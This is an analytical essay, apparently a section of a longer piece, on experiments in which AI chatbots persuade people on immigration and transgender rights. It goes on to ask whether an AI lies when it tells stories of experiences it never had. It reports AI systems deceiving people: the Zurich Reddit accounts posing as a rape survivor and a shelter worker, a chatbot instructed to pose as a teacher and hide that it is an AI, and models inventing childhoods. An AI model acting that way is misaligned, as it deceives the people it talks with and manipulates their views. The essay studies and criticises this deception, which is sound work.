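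The story's subject also mattered. Many Colombians worry that migrants burden public services. A story about a migrant who supported himself by working in the sugar cane fields addressed that worry, and it raised support for open immigration by 0.10 across the three experiments. Two weeks after people watched the video version, it still had most of its effect on warmth toward migrants, while the effects of the medicine story had fallen by more than half. A well-chosen subject may therefore make up for some of what a written story lacks.

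These survey effects, and the 0.20 for the teachers' union video in the previous section, are not directly comparable to the smaller 0.08 from the doorstep. Most of them come from questions that people answered minutes after the story, and the participants had already agreed to take a survey. Field trials measure attitudes days or months later and also count people who shut the door. Survey respondents also had no chance to object to a story or ask about it. A chatbot that relays a true story would have to handle objections and questions without a person there to answer for the story.

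## What happened when an AI held the conversation?

Several research teams have had chatbots hold conversations modelled on deep canvassing. Attitudes usually moved in the intended direction right after the conversation. The experiments differ in how long the change lasted, who the chatbot claimed to be, and where its stories came from.

### An AI canvasser on immigration

*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, came closest to the Tennessee conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to one of two conversations with a large language model. One was a deep-canvassing conversation about undocumented immigration, and the other was a placebo with the same structure but about smartphone preferences.

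Right after the conversation, the immigration group was less prejudiced than the smartphone group by d = 0.12 and more supportive of pro-immigration policies by d = 0.14. Human canvassers in Experiment 1 had an effect of 0.08, but comparing a survey result with a doorstep one favors the AI. With about 550 people in each group, the AI estimates also have a margin of error of about ±0.12, unless the researchers narrowed it by adjusting for people's earlier answers.

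Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, the immigration group still scored 2.56 points lower on a 0-to-100 prejudice scale. The p-value of 0.005 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 4.3 points.

It is less clear how much of the initial effect lasted. *Deep canvassing using AI*, an earlier version of the paper, reported slightly larger immediate effects that lasted at 30–40% of their initial size, which would be a d of 0.04 to 0.06. That is hard to reconcile with the 2.56-point difference, which would equal a d of 0.05 only if the standard deviation were about 50 points, the most that a scale from 0 to 100 allows. If the standard deviation were 25 points, the difference would be d = 0.10, or most of the initial effect. The researchers probably changed the measure or the analysis between versions.

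### The story that went with the largest changes

Costello and colleagues also coded the transcripts, with help from a language model, to find which kinds of exchange went with the largest changes. In the sequence that best predicted change on both prejudice and policy, the AI asked about the participant's experience with immigration, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that contained only information did not predict change.

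This resembles perspective-getting, which worked by itself in Kalla and Broockman's field studies. It also suits an AI because the story is about an immigrant, so neither the AI nor the participant needs a personal story.

But the researchers did not randomly assign who heard a story, so they can't tell whether the stories caused the change. The AI told a story only when a participant answered its question and said they had no experience. A participant who began with objections about crime or taxes probably got facts in reply. Willing participants would then have heard more stories, and resistant ones more facts, regardless of how persuasive either was.

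An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 people talk with the AI. Fifty are open-minded and move six points whatever it says, and the other fifty don't move at all. The AI tells a story to 40 of the open-minded people and 10 of the others. The 50 people who heard a story moved 4.8 points on average, and the 50 who didn't moved 1.2. Conversations with a story look four times as effective as those without, though the stories had no effect.

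The finding is still more believable than this example suggests, because stories also had an effect in the two trials where researchers did assign them at random, Experiment 1 and the video conversations of Santoro and colleagues. In both trials, though, a human canvasser told the stories.

### Did the immigrants in the stories exist?

Nobody has established whether the AI's stories were about real people. Costello and colleagues call them concrete, but an invented story can be concrete too. *Human-AI dialogue research*, a list of papers by Rand, Pennycook and Costello's team, links to a website where anyone can browse the conversations, though a transcript alone would rarely settle the matter. A story about a girl who came to Texas at six and became a nurse reads the same whether the researchers supplied it from an interview, the model learned it from a news article, or the model made it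 up. To tell these apart, one would need the researchers' instructions to the model and any documents that came with them.

The AI more likely generated these stories than used real ones. Without documented cases to draw on, a language model composes a plausible story from patterns in its training text and can't reliably check whether the person existed. The result shows that an AI can change attitudes in a conversation that includes an immigrant's story, but not that a true story from an AI would work as well.

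Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, built a chatbot that talked with people over social media about prejudice against transgender people. It detected which topics a person raised and replied with a relevant message that the researchers had prepared in advance, so it could not make up a story during the conversation. Some messages gave information, and others described experiences in the third person rather than as the chatbot's own. The researchers adapted the scripts from those that transgender allies had used in the original canvassing study, and the chatbot encouraged people to imagine a transgender person's point of view.

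People can check every story in a prepared script before anyone hears it, though using a script doesn't guarantee that the stories are true. But the program could only choose among the messages it had, while a language model can respond to whatever the person just wrote.

Offer-Westort's team estimated positive and statistically significant effects after adjusting for participants' characteristics and reweighting the data. The main weakness is that people dropped out of the groups at different rates. Suppose 100 people start a conversation about transgender people and the 20 most hostile quit, while nobody leaves the comparison group. The remaining 80 will look more tolerant than the comparison group even if no one has changed their mind.

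Researchers can deal with this by calculating the smallest and largest effects that are possible given the dropouts' missing answers. In this trial, that range included zero, so the dropouts could account for the whole result, though this is the worst case and not the most likely one. Kalla and Broockman had less trouble with this because they surveyed voters separately from the visit and included those who had broken off the conversation.

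### A chatbot against a teacher on video

These two experiments did not compare the AI with a person. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) did, though only with a person on film. The team wrote the chatbot's instructions using the training materials from Joshua Kalla's canvassing trials.

In December 2024 they recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The policy was the one Santoro and colleagues had used, in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups:

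- The placebo group watched a video on an unrelated subject.
- The human persuasion group watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy. He had taught undocumented students who excelled at school but could not afford college.
- One chatbot group talked by text with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, which introduced itself as an AI assistant named Claude.
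- The other chatbot group talked with the same model, which introduced itself as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, Texas. Its instructions told it not to say it was an AI.

In both chatbot groups, the AI opened by stating its position and asking for the participant's. The researchers then measured support with three questions about college costs for undocumented immigrants, each on a five-point scale, and averaged the answers.

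The chatbots raised average support by 0.36 points compared with the placebo, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who answered again, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20, more than half their original size. On the tuition question alone, each approach raised the share of supporters by about 16 percentage points at first and by 7 points after five weeks.

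Posing as a teacher did not help right after the conversation, when the estimated difference between Nicole and the self-declared AI was 0.00 points (standard error 0.033). That rules out an advantage of more than about 0.065 points, less than a fifth of the chatbots' effect. The follow-up is less conclusive, because the estimate was 0.018 in Nicole's favour and the confidence interval reaches 0.09, nearly half of the remaining effect. An advantage that appeared only later would be odd, but the experiment can't rule it out.

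A chatbot that says it is an AI can therefore match a teacher's personal reason, but only under conditions like those tested here, where the teacher was on video and could not answer doubts or ask questions as the chatbot could. The researchers chose his video because it had been highly persuasive in the earlier experiment by Santoro and colleagues, so it was a demanding benchmark for a film, but they did not test the chatbot against a live canvasser.

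### What the chatbot was told to say

Chen and colleagues published their instructions to the model. They told it to listen, to write no more than 60 words at a time, to name the participant's emotions and to make itself "vulnerable" to build a connection. They also gave it rebuttals to three common objections: that students should become legal residents first, that cheaper tuition would attract more illegal immigration, and that immigrants bring crime.

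The model had instructions to share real stories of undocumented students who had succeeded, but in this experiment the instructions included no stories, so any it told would have had to come from its memory. If a story failed to persuade, the model was supposed to try facts.

In the sample conversation the researchers published, the AI didn't tell any individual's story. The participant wanted to put citizens and legal residents first. The AI acknowledged the point, then explained that a young person usually needs an employer to sponsor them for a specialized skill and can't acquire that skill without going to college, a difficulty many people don't know about. The conversation was closer to the short one in Experiment 1, with its listening, corrections and arguments, than to an exchange of stories.

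One sample can't show how often the AI told stories in the other conversations, but the conversations were short. The median participant wrote about 99 words in four messages, and the chatbot wrote 258 words in five. That leaves little room for the kind of story canvassers tell over 11 minutes.

In March 2025, Chen and colleagues ran another experiment with 5,267 people and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and this time they supplied stories. The immigration instructions described the model as an AI assistant, then gave examples of personal stories it could tell. In one, the speaker had taught at a middle school in Tennessee and coached its soccer team. In another, the speaker's neighbour had a son named Miguel, who worked in construction because he could not afford to study engineering. On the minimum wage, the speaker had a cousin in his first job at a grocery store. The model could adapt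 these stories or "create similar ones", although the immigration instructions also called for real stories.

An AI assistant has never coached soccer, so a model that told the first story as its own would have been describing an experience it never had. The instructions also left it free to invent a new Miguel for every participant.

The experiment compared the chatbot with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. On the minimum wage, both argued against an increase to $15 an hour. The table shows effects in points on a five-point scale, measured right after the conversation or video. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant. The researchers estimated the last column separately, so it doesn't always equal the difference between the other two.

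| Policy | Chatbot against placebo | Advertisement against placebo | Chatbot against advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.03* |
| Restroom access for transgender people | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.13 |
| Opposition to a $15 minimum wage | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.03* |

Across the three issues, the advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot, by 0.06 points. The chatbot was clearly behind only on transgender people's use of restrooms, which was also the subject of the video that canvassers showed at the door in Experiment 2.

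The supplied stories gave the chatbot no visible advantage. It had matched the teacher's video on tuition before it was given any stories, and it only matched an advertisement on the same policy once it had them. If the stories had added much, the chatbot should have outperformed the advertisement. This is weak evidence, because the model and the video both changed between the two comparisons, and we can't tell from the instructions how often the model used the stories.

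### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take a survey, and most were paid for it. To see whether other people would talk to an AI, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting them to chat with one. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote at least one message. When the researchers offered a dollar, the user wrote nothing in 59% of the conversations. In Experiment 1, by contrast, about 70% of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full conversation stayed to the end.

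Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuades, against $100 for video advertising. They assumed that the chatbot would have the same effect in the real world as in the survey, but that the video would keep only 1% of its effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effectiveness.

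So an AI canvasser may do well once someone is talking to it but still reach few people. That weakness is unrelated to whether its stories are true.

### Gains that faded within a week

Durability was a bigger problem in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026). In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 US adults either to discuss transgender rights with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about six exchanges or to have no conversation.

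Every participant had first filled in a questionnaire about how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, five values that some psychologists use to describe people's moral outlooks. The chatbot received the answers, with instructions to frame its case in terms of what the participant valued most. For someone who cared about authority, for example, it might cite the medical associations that support transgender healthcare.

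The researchers modelled the rest of the conversation on deep canvassing. The chatbot was to bring out the participant's values, affirm them, and build understanding through "shared values or personal stories (simulated)", so invented stories were part of the design. An earlier draft, *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale?* (2024), describes other features that made the exchange resemble a human one. The chatbot asked whether participants knew anyone transgender, and a short delay before each message imitated a person typing.

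In the researchers' published sample conversation, the chatbot opened with a friendly message that did not mention it was an AI. Later it appealed to "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness". It told no story in that conversation, but it did in another exchange the researchers use to illustrate their method. A participant said they would support transgender rights only if they knew a transgender person. The chatbot offered to tell them what families had gone through, then described a mother whose support for her transgender son had brought the two closer. This is nearly the sequence that predicted change in Costello and colleagues' transcripts. The chatbot gave no name or source for the mother, so the participant could not have found out whether she existed.

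The table gives the estimates that adjust for people's characteristics and for who dropped out. Warmth is in points on a thermometer from 0 to 100, and the other rows are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Right after the conversation | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people | 3.9 | 1.7* |
| Agreement with equal rights and protections | 0.09 | 0.09* |
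| Willingness to sign petitions, share messages and discuss the issue | 0.23 | 0.04* |
| All three combined | 0.22 | 0.10* |

The researchers conclude that the gains diminished. This is true of warmth and even more so of willingness to act, but the estimate for agreement with equal rights hardly changed. It stopped being statistically significant because only 1,155 people answered the second survey, compared with 2,681 for the first, which made the estimate less precise. The gain in support for equal rights may have lasted, but we can't tell from this experiment.

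Willingness to act rose the most, but the increase later nearly disappeared, which suggests that participants were being polite or were carried along by the conversation more than they were convinced. In the published conversation, the chatbot asked the participant to consider contacting lawmakers, and when the participant said yes, it summed up what the two had "agreed". Someone who has just said yes to a chatbot will probably say yes to a similar question on the next page. A comparison group that had talked with the AI about something else would have helped show whether participants generally wanted to please, but the researchers chose to compare the conversation with no treatment, as a campaign would.

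Another concern is that 12.2% of participants in the chatbot group left before answering the first set of questions, compared with 1.5% in the group that had no conversation. Crabtree and colleagues recalculated the effects assuming that the missing people were those who would most change the answer. Willingness to act still rose, by 0.07, but warmth fell by 2 points. That assumption is extreme, and the effects held up under the researchers' other adjustments, but the calculation shows that results are much harder to interpret when people can leave a conversation with one click.

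The researchers also used a language model to rate how well the chatbot had matched each participant's values. The chatbot emphasized fairness most in about nine conversations out of ten, even with people who cared more about loyalty or authority. It used both of a participant's leading values in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. Right after the conversation, participants whose two leading values the chatbot had used were about 4.8 points warmer toward transgender people than those for whom it had used neither, after adjustment for other differences. A week later, the researchers detected no link. As with storytelling in the immigration transcripts, they observed matching but did not assign it, and they treat the result as suggestive.

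Nobody knows why these gains faded faster than those on tuition, because the experiments differed in their issues, models, questions and comparison groups. The tuition chatbot may have given people information they could remember, such as why a student can't simply apply for legal status, while the transgender-rights chatbot mostly gave them a reason to feel that their existing values supported the opposite view. An experiment would have to vary the two kinds of content to test this.

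### Do facts persuade better than stories?

The main disagreement about how AI persuades is over the role of stories. Costello and colleagues found that stories were associated with attitude change and that information alone was not, but the tuition conversations suggest that an AI can do well with explanations and rebuttals.

Research on conspiracy theories also favours facts. Crabtree and colleagues, reviewing that work, describe AI systems as reducing belief in conspiracy theories "through rational discourse". Costello, Pennycook and Rand credited facts in one of those papers, *Just the facts*, but they also worked on the immigration experiment, which found that stories mattered more.

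Experiments in which researchers randomly assign the AI's approach are better evidence than transcripts, because willing listeners can't end up in one group. According to Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, a team led by the political scientist Lisa Argyle ran two such experiments with nearly 3,700 adults in the United States. One concerned immigration and the other the school curriculum. The AI always argued against the participant's original view, in one of four ways:

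- It wrote a single paragraph with the strongest general case.
- It wrote a message tailored to the participant's demographic details.
- It debated with the participant over six turns, countering objections and asking questions.
- It held a motivational interview over six turns, a technique from therapy that uses reflective questions to help people find their own reasons for changing.

The researchers checked that the core arguments were the same in all four. Compared with a control group, participants moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points toward the opposing view. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations did better than the single paragraph, and the motivational interview was often the least effective.

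The motivational interview is the closest of the four to deep canvassing, because both rely on self-persuasion. Its weak results are consistent with Santoro and colleagues' finding that good listening did not make human canvassers more persuasive.

### How both findings could be true

According to Petrova, all four approaches that Argyle's team tested presented the same arguments, and none centred on a story. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that tailoring or conversation adds much to an argument, but they provide little evidence about what a story adds. Costello and colleagues do have evidence on that question, although it is only a correlation.

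The outcomes also differed. An opinion about a policy depends partly on beliefs about how things work, which facts can correct. Someone who thinks undocumented students should get legal status before they get cheaper tuition may reconsider on learning that most have no way to apply for it. No single fact can refute dislike of a group, because dislike isn't a belief about how things work. Argyle's experiments are consistent with this. Participants moderated their opinions on policy but seldom came to respect their political opponents more, except in the conversations about schools, where the AI had argued for social tolerance as part of its case.

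Facts may be enough to change an opinion on a policy, but stories evidently can do it too. In the immigration transcripts, the story sequence was the best predictor of change on both policy and prejudice. In Experiment 1, the stories' lasting effect was clearer on policy than on prejudice. The evidence therefore doesn't clearly favor facts for changing policy opinions and stories for reducing prejudice.

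An AI may also be better with facts than a canvasser. Arguments alone had no detectable effect in the short conversation of Experiment 1, where canvassers worked from a script. A language model can give a relevant answer to almost any objection within seconds, and it doesn't get tired or lose its place. Part of the gap between the chatbot and canvasser results must come from timing and setting, but the tuition chatbot kept more than half of its effect for five weeks, which is hard to explain by timing alone. A language model may also state false facts just as fluently, so persuasive information from an AI isn't automatically honest either.

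To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to hear either a documented story or an equally long set of facts from the same chatbot. They would have to measure both prejudice and policy opinions weeks later, and keep surveying the people who quit. The answer matters more for an AI than for a canvasser. If facts account for most of the effect, the AI loses little by having no life to draw on. But if the effect depends on stories, it needs a supply of true ones, because making one up is likely to be easier than finding one.

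## Is it dishonest for an AI to tell of an experience it never had?

In one experiment, AI accounts told people made-up life stories without disclosing that a machine had written them. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and they award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the team did not ask the moderators beforehand.

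404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several comments in which some of the accounts argued from the personal experience of people who did not exist. One account claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at fifteen. Another criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". A third complained about setting men against women, writing "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" how it hurts vulnerable people.

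The team described its method and results in *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), a draft written while the experiment was still running. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalized replies, they also received the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the writer's last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, the team used a model it had trained further on comments that had won deltas. The software produced 16 drafts for every post, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament.

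The generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time, the personalized ones 18%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. Direct replies by ordinary users earned one about 3% of the time, but the comparison has weaknesses. The team assigned the type of AI reply at random, while the human commenters chose which posts to answer. The team also replied to 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because it discarded posts that had since disappeared. A delta is also a public concession, and nobody surveyed the posters weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

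The researchers did not compare comments that claimed a personal history with comments that only made an argument, so the experiment cannot show that the invented survivor or shelter worker persuaded anyone. It does show that such claims can pass unnoticed. According to the team, no user ever suggested that an AI might have written the comments.

### The reaction, and what became of the paper

The researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, who told users about it on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologized for breaking the rule on AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling people would have made the study unfeasible. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the moderators rejected the claim that the experiment's novelty excused it.

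Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users stopped trusting that they were talking with people.

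The university's ethics commission investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators also wanted the university to stop the paper. The university said it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit prepared formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. By 30 April the public link to the draft no longer worked, and Retraction Watch replaced it with a copy it had downloaded.

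### How often do chatbots invent a past?

The Zurich accounts existed to win arguments. Chatbots that people use for ordinary purposes also claim experiences they never had, but how often depends heavily on what the user says.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Gemini 1.5 Pro also played the user, holding 960 conversations of five exchanges with each model. Many opening messages invited a personal answer, for example by asking what the model had enjoyed most as a child. Three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then checked every reply for 13 kinds of human-like behaviour, and the researchers counted a behaviour as present when two of the three agreed. One of the 13 was claiming a personal history, such as childhood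 memories, life events or places lived.

Using "I" and "my" and affirming the user's feelings were the only behaviors that appeared in more than half the messages of all four models. The researchers suspect that developers train their models to be friendly but to avoid mentioning a family or a childhood. Models trained this way can still claim experiences they never had. In a sample exchange, a user who got anxious at parties asked how the model dealt with uncomfortable situations. "For me, I've found it helpful to take some deep breaths," it replied, and added that it would step outside for a few minutes if things got overwhelming. Most people would hardly notice this, but the model was still describing an invented experience as if it had happened.

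Short tests can miss such claims, because for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second exchange or later. A human-like claim in one reply also made another more likely in the next. A conversation modelled on deep canvassing runs for many exchanges and centres on personal matters, so these behaviours have many chances to appear.

In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Jihong Chen (2026; not the Chen who led the tuition experiments) directly measured how often a model invents a past for itself. In a first attempt, simulated users leaned on the model for support but did not ask for anything personal in return, and the model almost never invented a past. When users instead described a concrete experience and asked the model to respond in kind, it invented a past on about 39% of turns, giving itself pets, a recent breakup and a working-class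 childhood with a particular mother.

With a plain instruction to be an assistant, the rate was 22%, so role-play does not explain all of it. When Chen told the model that it had no past, the rate fell to 1%, while an unrelated extra instruction did not have this effect. These results come from one researcher's preprint and a single model, which Chen does not name for this result. The material was designed to draw out such claims, so neither 22% nor 39% is an estimate of the rate in everyday use. But narrative exchange consists of the same request that raised the rate, since voters are asked to tell a story just after hearing one. A canvassing chatbot with no instruction about its lack of a past will probably invent an experience eventually, and adding one sentence to its instructions may prevent most of these inventions.

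### Is it a lie?

An AI's story about its own past is a lie if four claims hold:

1. Someone who says "this happened to me" asserts that it happened to the speaker.
2. It did not happen.
3. The speaker means the listener to believe it and to give it weight.
4. Asserting what one knows to be false, so that a listener will believe it, is lying.

Nobody seriously disputes that the events in an AI's story about its own past did not happen. A person who tells a false story about his youth may have misremembered it, but an AI had no youth to misremember. Chen therefore calls any past that a model describes in the first person a fabrication "by construction".

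Whether a first-person story asserts anything depends on the setting. An actor who says "I killed the king" is not confessing, and a novelist who writes "I was born in 1802" is not claiming that birth year. On r/ChangeMyView, people argue in earnest about their real opinions, so a reader has no reason to treat a survivor's account as fiction. The same is true in a conversation about immigration when someone has just asked the reader for their own memories.

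The speaker also means the listener to rely on the story, or there would be little reason to include it. A writer who says "I've seen firsthand" is asking readers to take an eyewitness's word for something about shelters that they can't check. Listeners also tend to think less critically about a story than about an argument, as explained in the first section. So a false story gives them bad evidence and makes them less likely to examine it.

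The case for calling such a story a lie is weakest where it assumes that the chatbot knows the story is false. *AI Gossip* (2025) reports that some philosophers and commentators think chatbots often produce false information but don't lie, because they predict text and have no experiences or intentions. On this view, a model that mentions its mother is not trying to deceive anybody. The paper itself argues that chatbots bullshit and also gossip. It uses "bullshit" in the technical sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in *On Bullshit*, where a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, while a liar does care because he wants to hide the truth.

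Even if a model can't lie, the people who use it can. The researchers in the Zurich experiment told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment by hand before posting it. So a person read the claim to be a rape survivor, knew it was false and let it go out to readers who would believe it. The same applies to the instructions that had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pose as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, because people wrote her biography.

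Blame is harder to assign when a model invents a past that nobody asked for. No person chose the false sentence, and perhaps no mind did either. The people who run the chatbot are then more like an employer whose salesman makes things up. They have not lied the first time it happens, but once they know about the habit and know that a short instruction nearly removes it, leaving the instruction out is at least negligent. The listener ends up with the same false belief whether or not anyone asked the model to invent the story.

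An AI could also mislead without stating anything false. A comment that begins "As parents, we all worry about this" lets readers conclude that a parent wrote it. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone is not in general better than lying to them. A campaign that wants to be honest therefore has to consider what its listeners will come to believe, not just whether each statement is true.

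### One story told five ways

Chen, Kalla and colleagues gave their chatbot stories to tell, including one about Miguel, a neighbour's son who could not afford to study engineering. How honest it is to tell such a story depends on how the AI tells it and what the listener knows.

Suppose an account that passes for human writes, "I wanted to be an engineer, but I couldn't afford college, so I work in construction." Readers will falsely believe that a person is talking to them and that he has lived through this, and they have no way to find out otherwise. This is the Zurich case, and whoever set up the account has met all the conditions for lying.

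Suppose a chatbot that has introduced itself as an AI says, "My neighbour's son Miguel had to give up engineering." The sentence is as false as before, but the listener can tell that it isn't literally true, because an AI has no neighbours. Some will take it as an invented illustration and others as a clumsy way of reporting a real case. Thomas Carson holds in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that people lie when they vouch for the truth of something they believe is false, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. On his definition, a witness who denies what everyone in court has seen on film is lying, although he fools nobody. It is unclear whether the chatbot is vouching for the story about Miguel, which is a good reason not to talk this way. Still, this does less harm than telling the story while posing as a human, because listeners know enough to correct the mistake.

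The third way is for an AI that has disclosed what it is to say, "Miguel is a young man in Tennessee who had to give up engineering," when no such man exists. I expect this to deceive more people than a false claim about the AI's own life, though it may seem milder. An AI can't have a neighbour, but it can have information about a young man in Tennessee, so knowing that the speaker is a machine doesn't warn the listener that Miguel is invented.

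This is also the form that matters most for canvassing, since hearing about an outgroup member seems to be the part of the conversation that works. The mother GPT-4o described to a participant in the transgender-rights experiment and the immigrants in the transcripts of Costello and colleagues may be examples of it.

A composite story, which combines several real people's experiences into one life, is harder to judge because every event in it happened to somebody. If the AI presents it as Miguel's life, the listener still believes in a person who doesn't exist, and may also misjudge how common such a life is. Suppose one undocumented student in ten has had to give up college, one in ten has a deported parent, and one in ten has cared for a sick sibling. If these misfortunes are unrelated, only one student in a thousand has suffered all three, but the composite Miguel makes such a life look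 ordinary. If the AI says that it put the story together from several people's accounts, the listener no longer believes that Miguel exists, but may still think lives like his are common.

Finally, the AI can say, "Imagine a student, let's call him Miguel, who wants to be an engineer." This makes no claim about a real person, so it isn't a lie. But the background facts still have to be true for the example to be honest, because people learn about the world from made-up examples. If the AI says Miguel can't get cheaper tuition in a state that offers it to students like him, the listener learns something false about the law.

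### Objections

Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI is a fair defence when it claims to have a neighbour, but not when it tells the story of the invented man in Tennessee, because people could still believe he exists. Even for first-person claims, disclosure may help less than one would hope. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they all knew was an AI. Those whose version showed many human-like behaviours rated it 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 3.25 for the version that showed few. This doesn't show that the participants were deceived, since people can find a chatbot human-like without believing it had a childhood, but it suggests that knowing a speaker is an AI doesn't cancel the effect of how it talks.

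A reader of Retraction Watch's article raised the related objection that the effect comes from the words, whoever wrote them, and that everybody on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. But a pseudonym hides only a name, and someone who writes under one can still truthfully report working at a shelter. If only the words mattered, the Zurich accounts could have made the same arguments without claiming to have seen anything.

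Fiction is a better defence, since novels and films change people's minds and nobody calls the novelist a liar, but deep canvassing differs from fiction in two ways. Readers know that a novel is invented and can decide how far to let it influence their politics, while a voter may not know that a canvasser's story is invented unless the canvasser says so. Deep canvassing also asks voters for their own stories in return, which a novel does not. Most voters who came to the door for the full conversation in Experiment 1 told a personal story, and many of those stories must have been private. A voter who tells a stranger about the worst month of her life, because the stranger has just described his, has given a real story in exchange for an invented one.

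An invented story about Miguel can mislead the listener even if, as others will say, there are many real people like him. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that 20% or 80% of undocumented students who want to go to college can't afford it. She then happens to meet one who can't. That is four times as likely if the true figure is 80%, so she should now be 80% sure of the higher figure. An AI could have made up the same student whichever figure was right, so hearing about him should leave her at 50%. If she thinks he is a real person the speaker happened to know, she will move to 80% on no evidence.

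A campaign that looks for a real Miguel also picks him for effect, so his story is little evidence of how common his situation is. But it does show that this happened to someone, and its details come from his life. The details of an invented story come from whatever the model has learned about people like him. Another Retraction Watch reader asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" would reflect actual single Black parents or remix stereotypes about them. Nobody can tell from the story, so it is hard to justify calling it true to type.

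The Zurich team relied on the importance of its cause to justify its deception. A campaign for immigrants' rights could do the same with more feeling, since an invented story might make people kinder to a group that suffers real hostility. Most people would accept such a lie in some cases, but there are two objections to it here. Anyone can use the argument, and a group that wants more deportations can invent a victim of an immigrant's crime as easily as its opponents can invent Miguel. The Zurich accounts already argued for more than one side, and one posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The benefit is also doubtful, because Nicole the teacher did no better than a chatbot that said it was an AI, at least right after the conversation.

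The good cause also doesn't explain why the people who were deceived had no say. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on unwitting users. If telling people in advance would spoil a study, researchers can still ask a community whether it accepts that kind of deception in general. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article, who took this idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok, guessed that the forum would have refused. If so, that is a reason not to run the experiment, and it doesn't excuse the failure to ask.

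The objection that human canvassers polish their stories is partly right. Canvassers tell the same story dozens of times, learn which details hold a voter's attention and leave out the dull parts. Some surely embellish the facts. eCFR's *§ 255.1 General considerations*, part of the American guidelines on advertising endorsements, allows an advertiser to reword an endorsement unless the advertisement presents the words as exact, but the endorsement must still reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. By that standard, a canvasser may tighten a true story but may not invent a grandmother. An AI should meet the same standard, but it has no life experience of its own to recount, so any true personal story it tells must be someone else's, and using that story honestly requires further conditions.

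### What developers and regulators forbid

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment not to allow their use for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. A chatbot that talks to thousands of voters about invented immigrants would be hard to reconcile with that commitment, which is less clear about a single made-up anecdote. Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Model Spec also sets default behaviours on honesty. A default describes what a model does when nobody has properly told it otherwise, so a user who asks for a ghost story told in the first person should get one.

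Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks with, even with white lies. The rule applies to sincere assertions, so role-play a user has set up and persuasive essays a user has requested do not count as lying. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude is not supposed to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

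The Nicole experiment took place in December 2024, before Anthropic published this text, but it shows where the rule would apply. The name alone might be acceptable as a persona. But the participants had not set up any role-play, so the claim that Nicole had a career as a teacher would count as a false sincere assertion. The model also could not have followed an instruction to hide that it was an AI from a participant who sincerely wanted to know.

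These documents state the companies' aims, which their models can fail to meet. They also apply only to each company's own products, so a campaign that runs an openly available model on its own computers can give the model any personal history it chooses.

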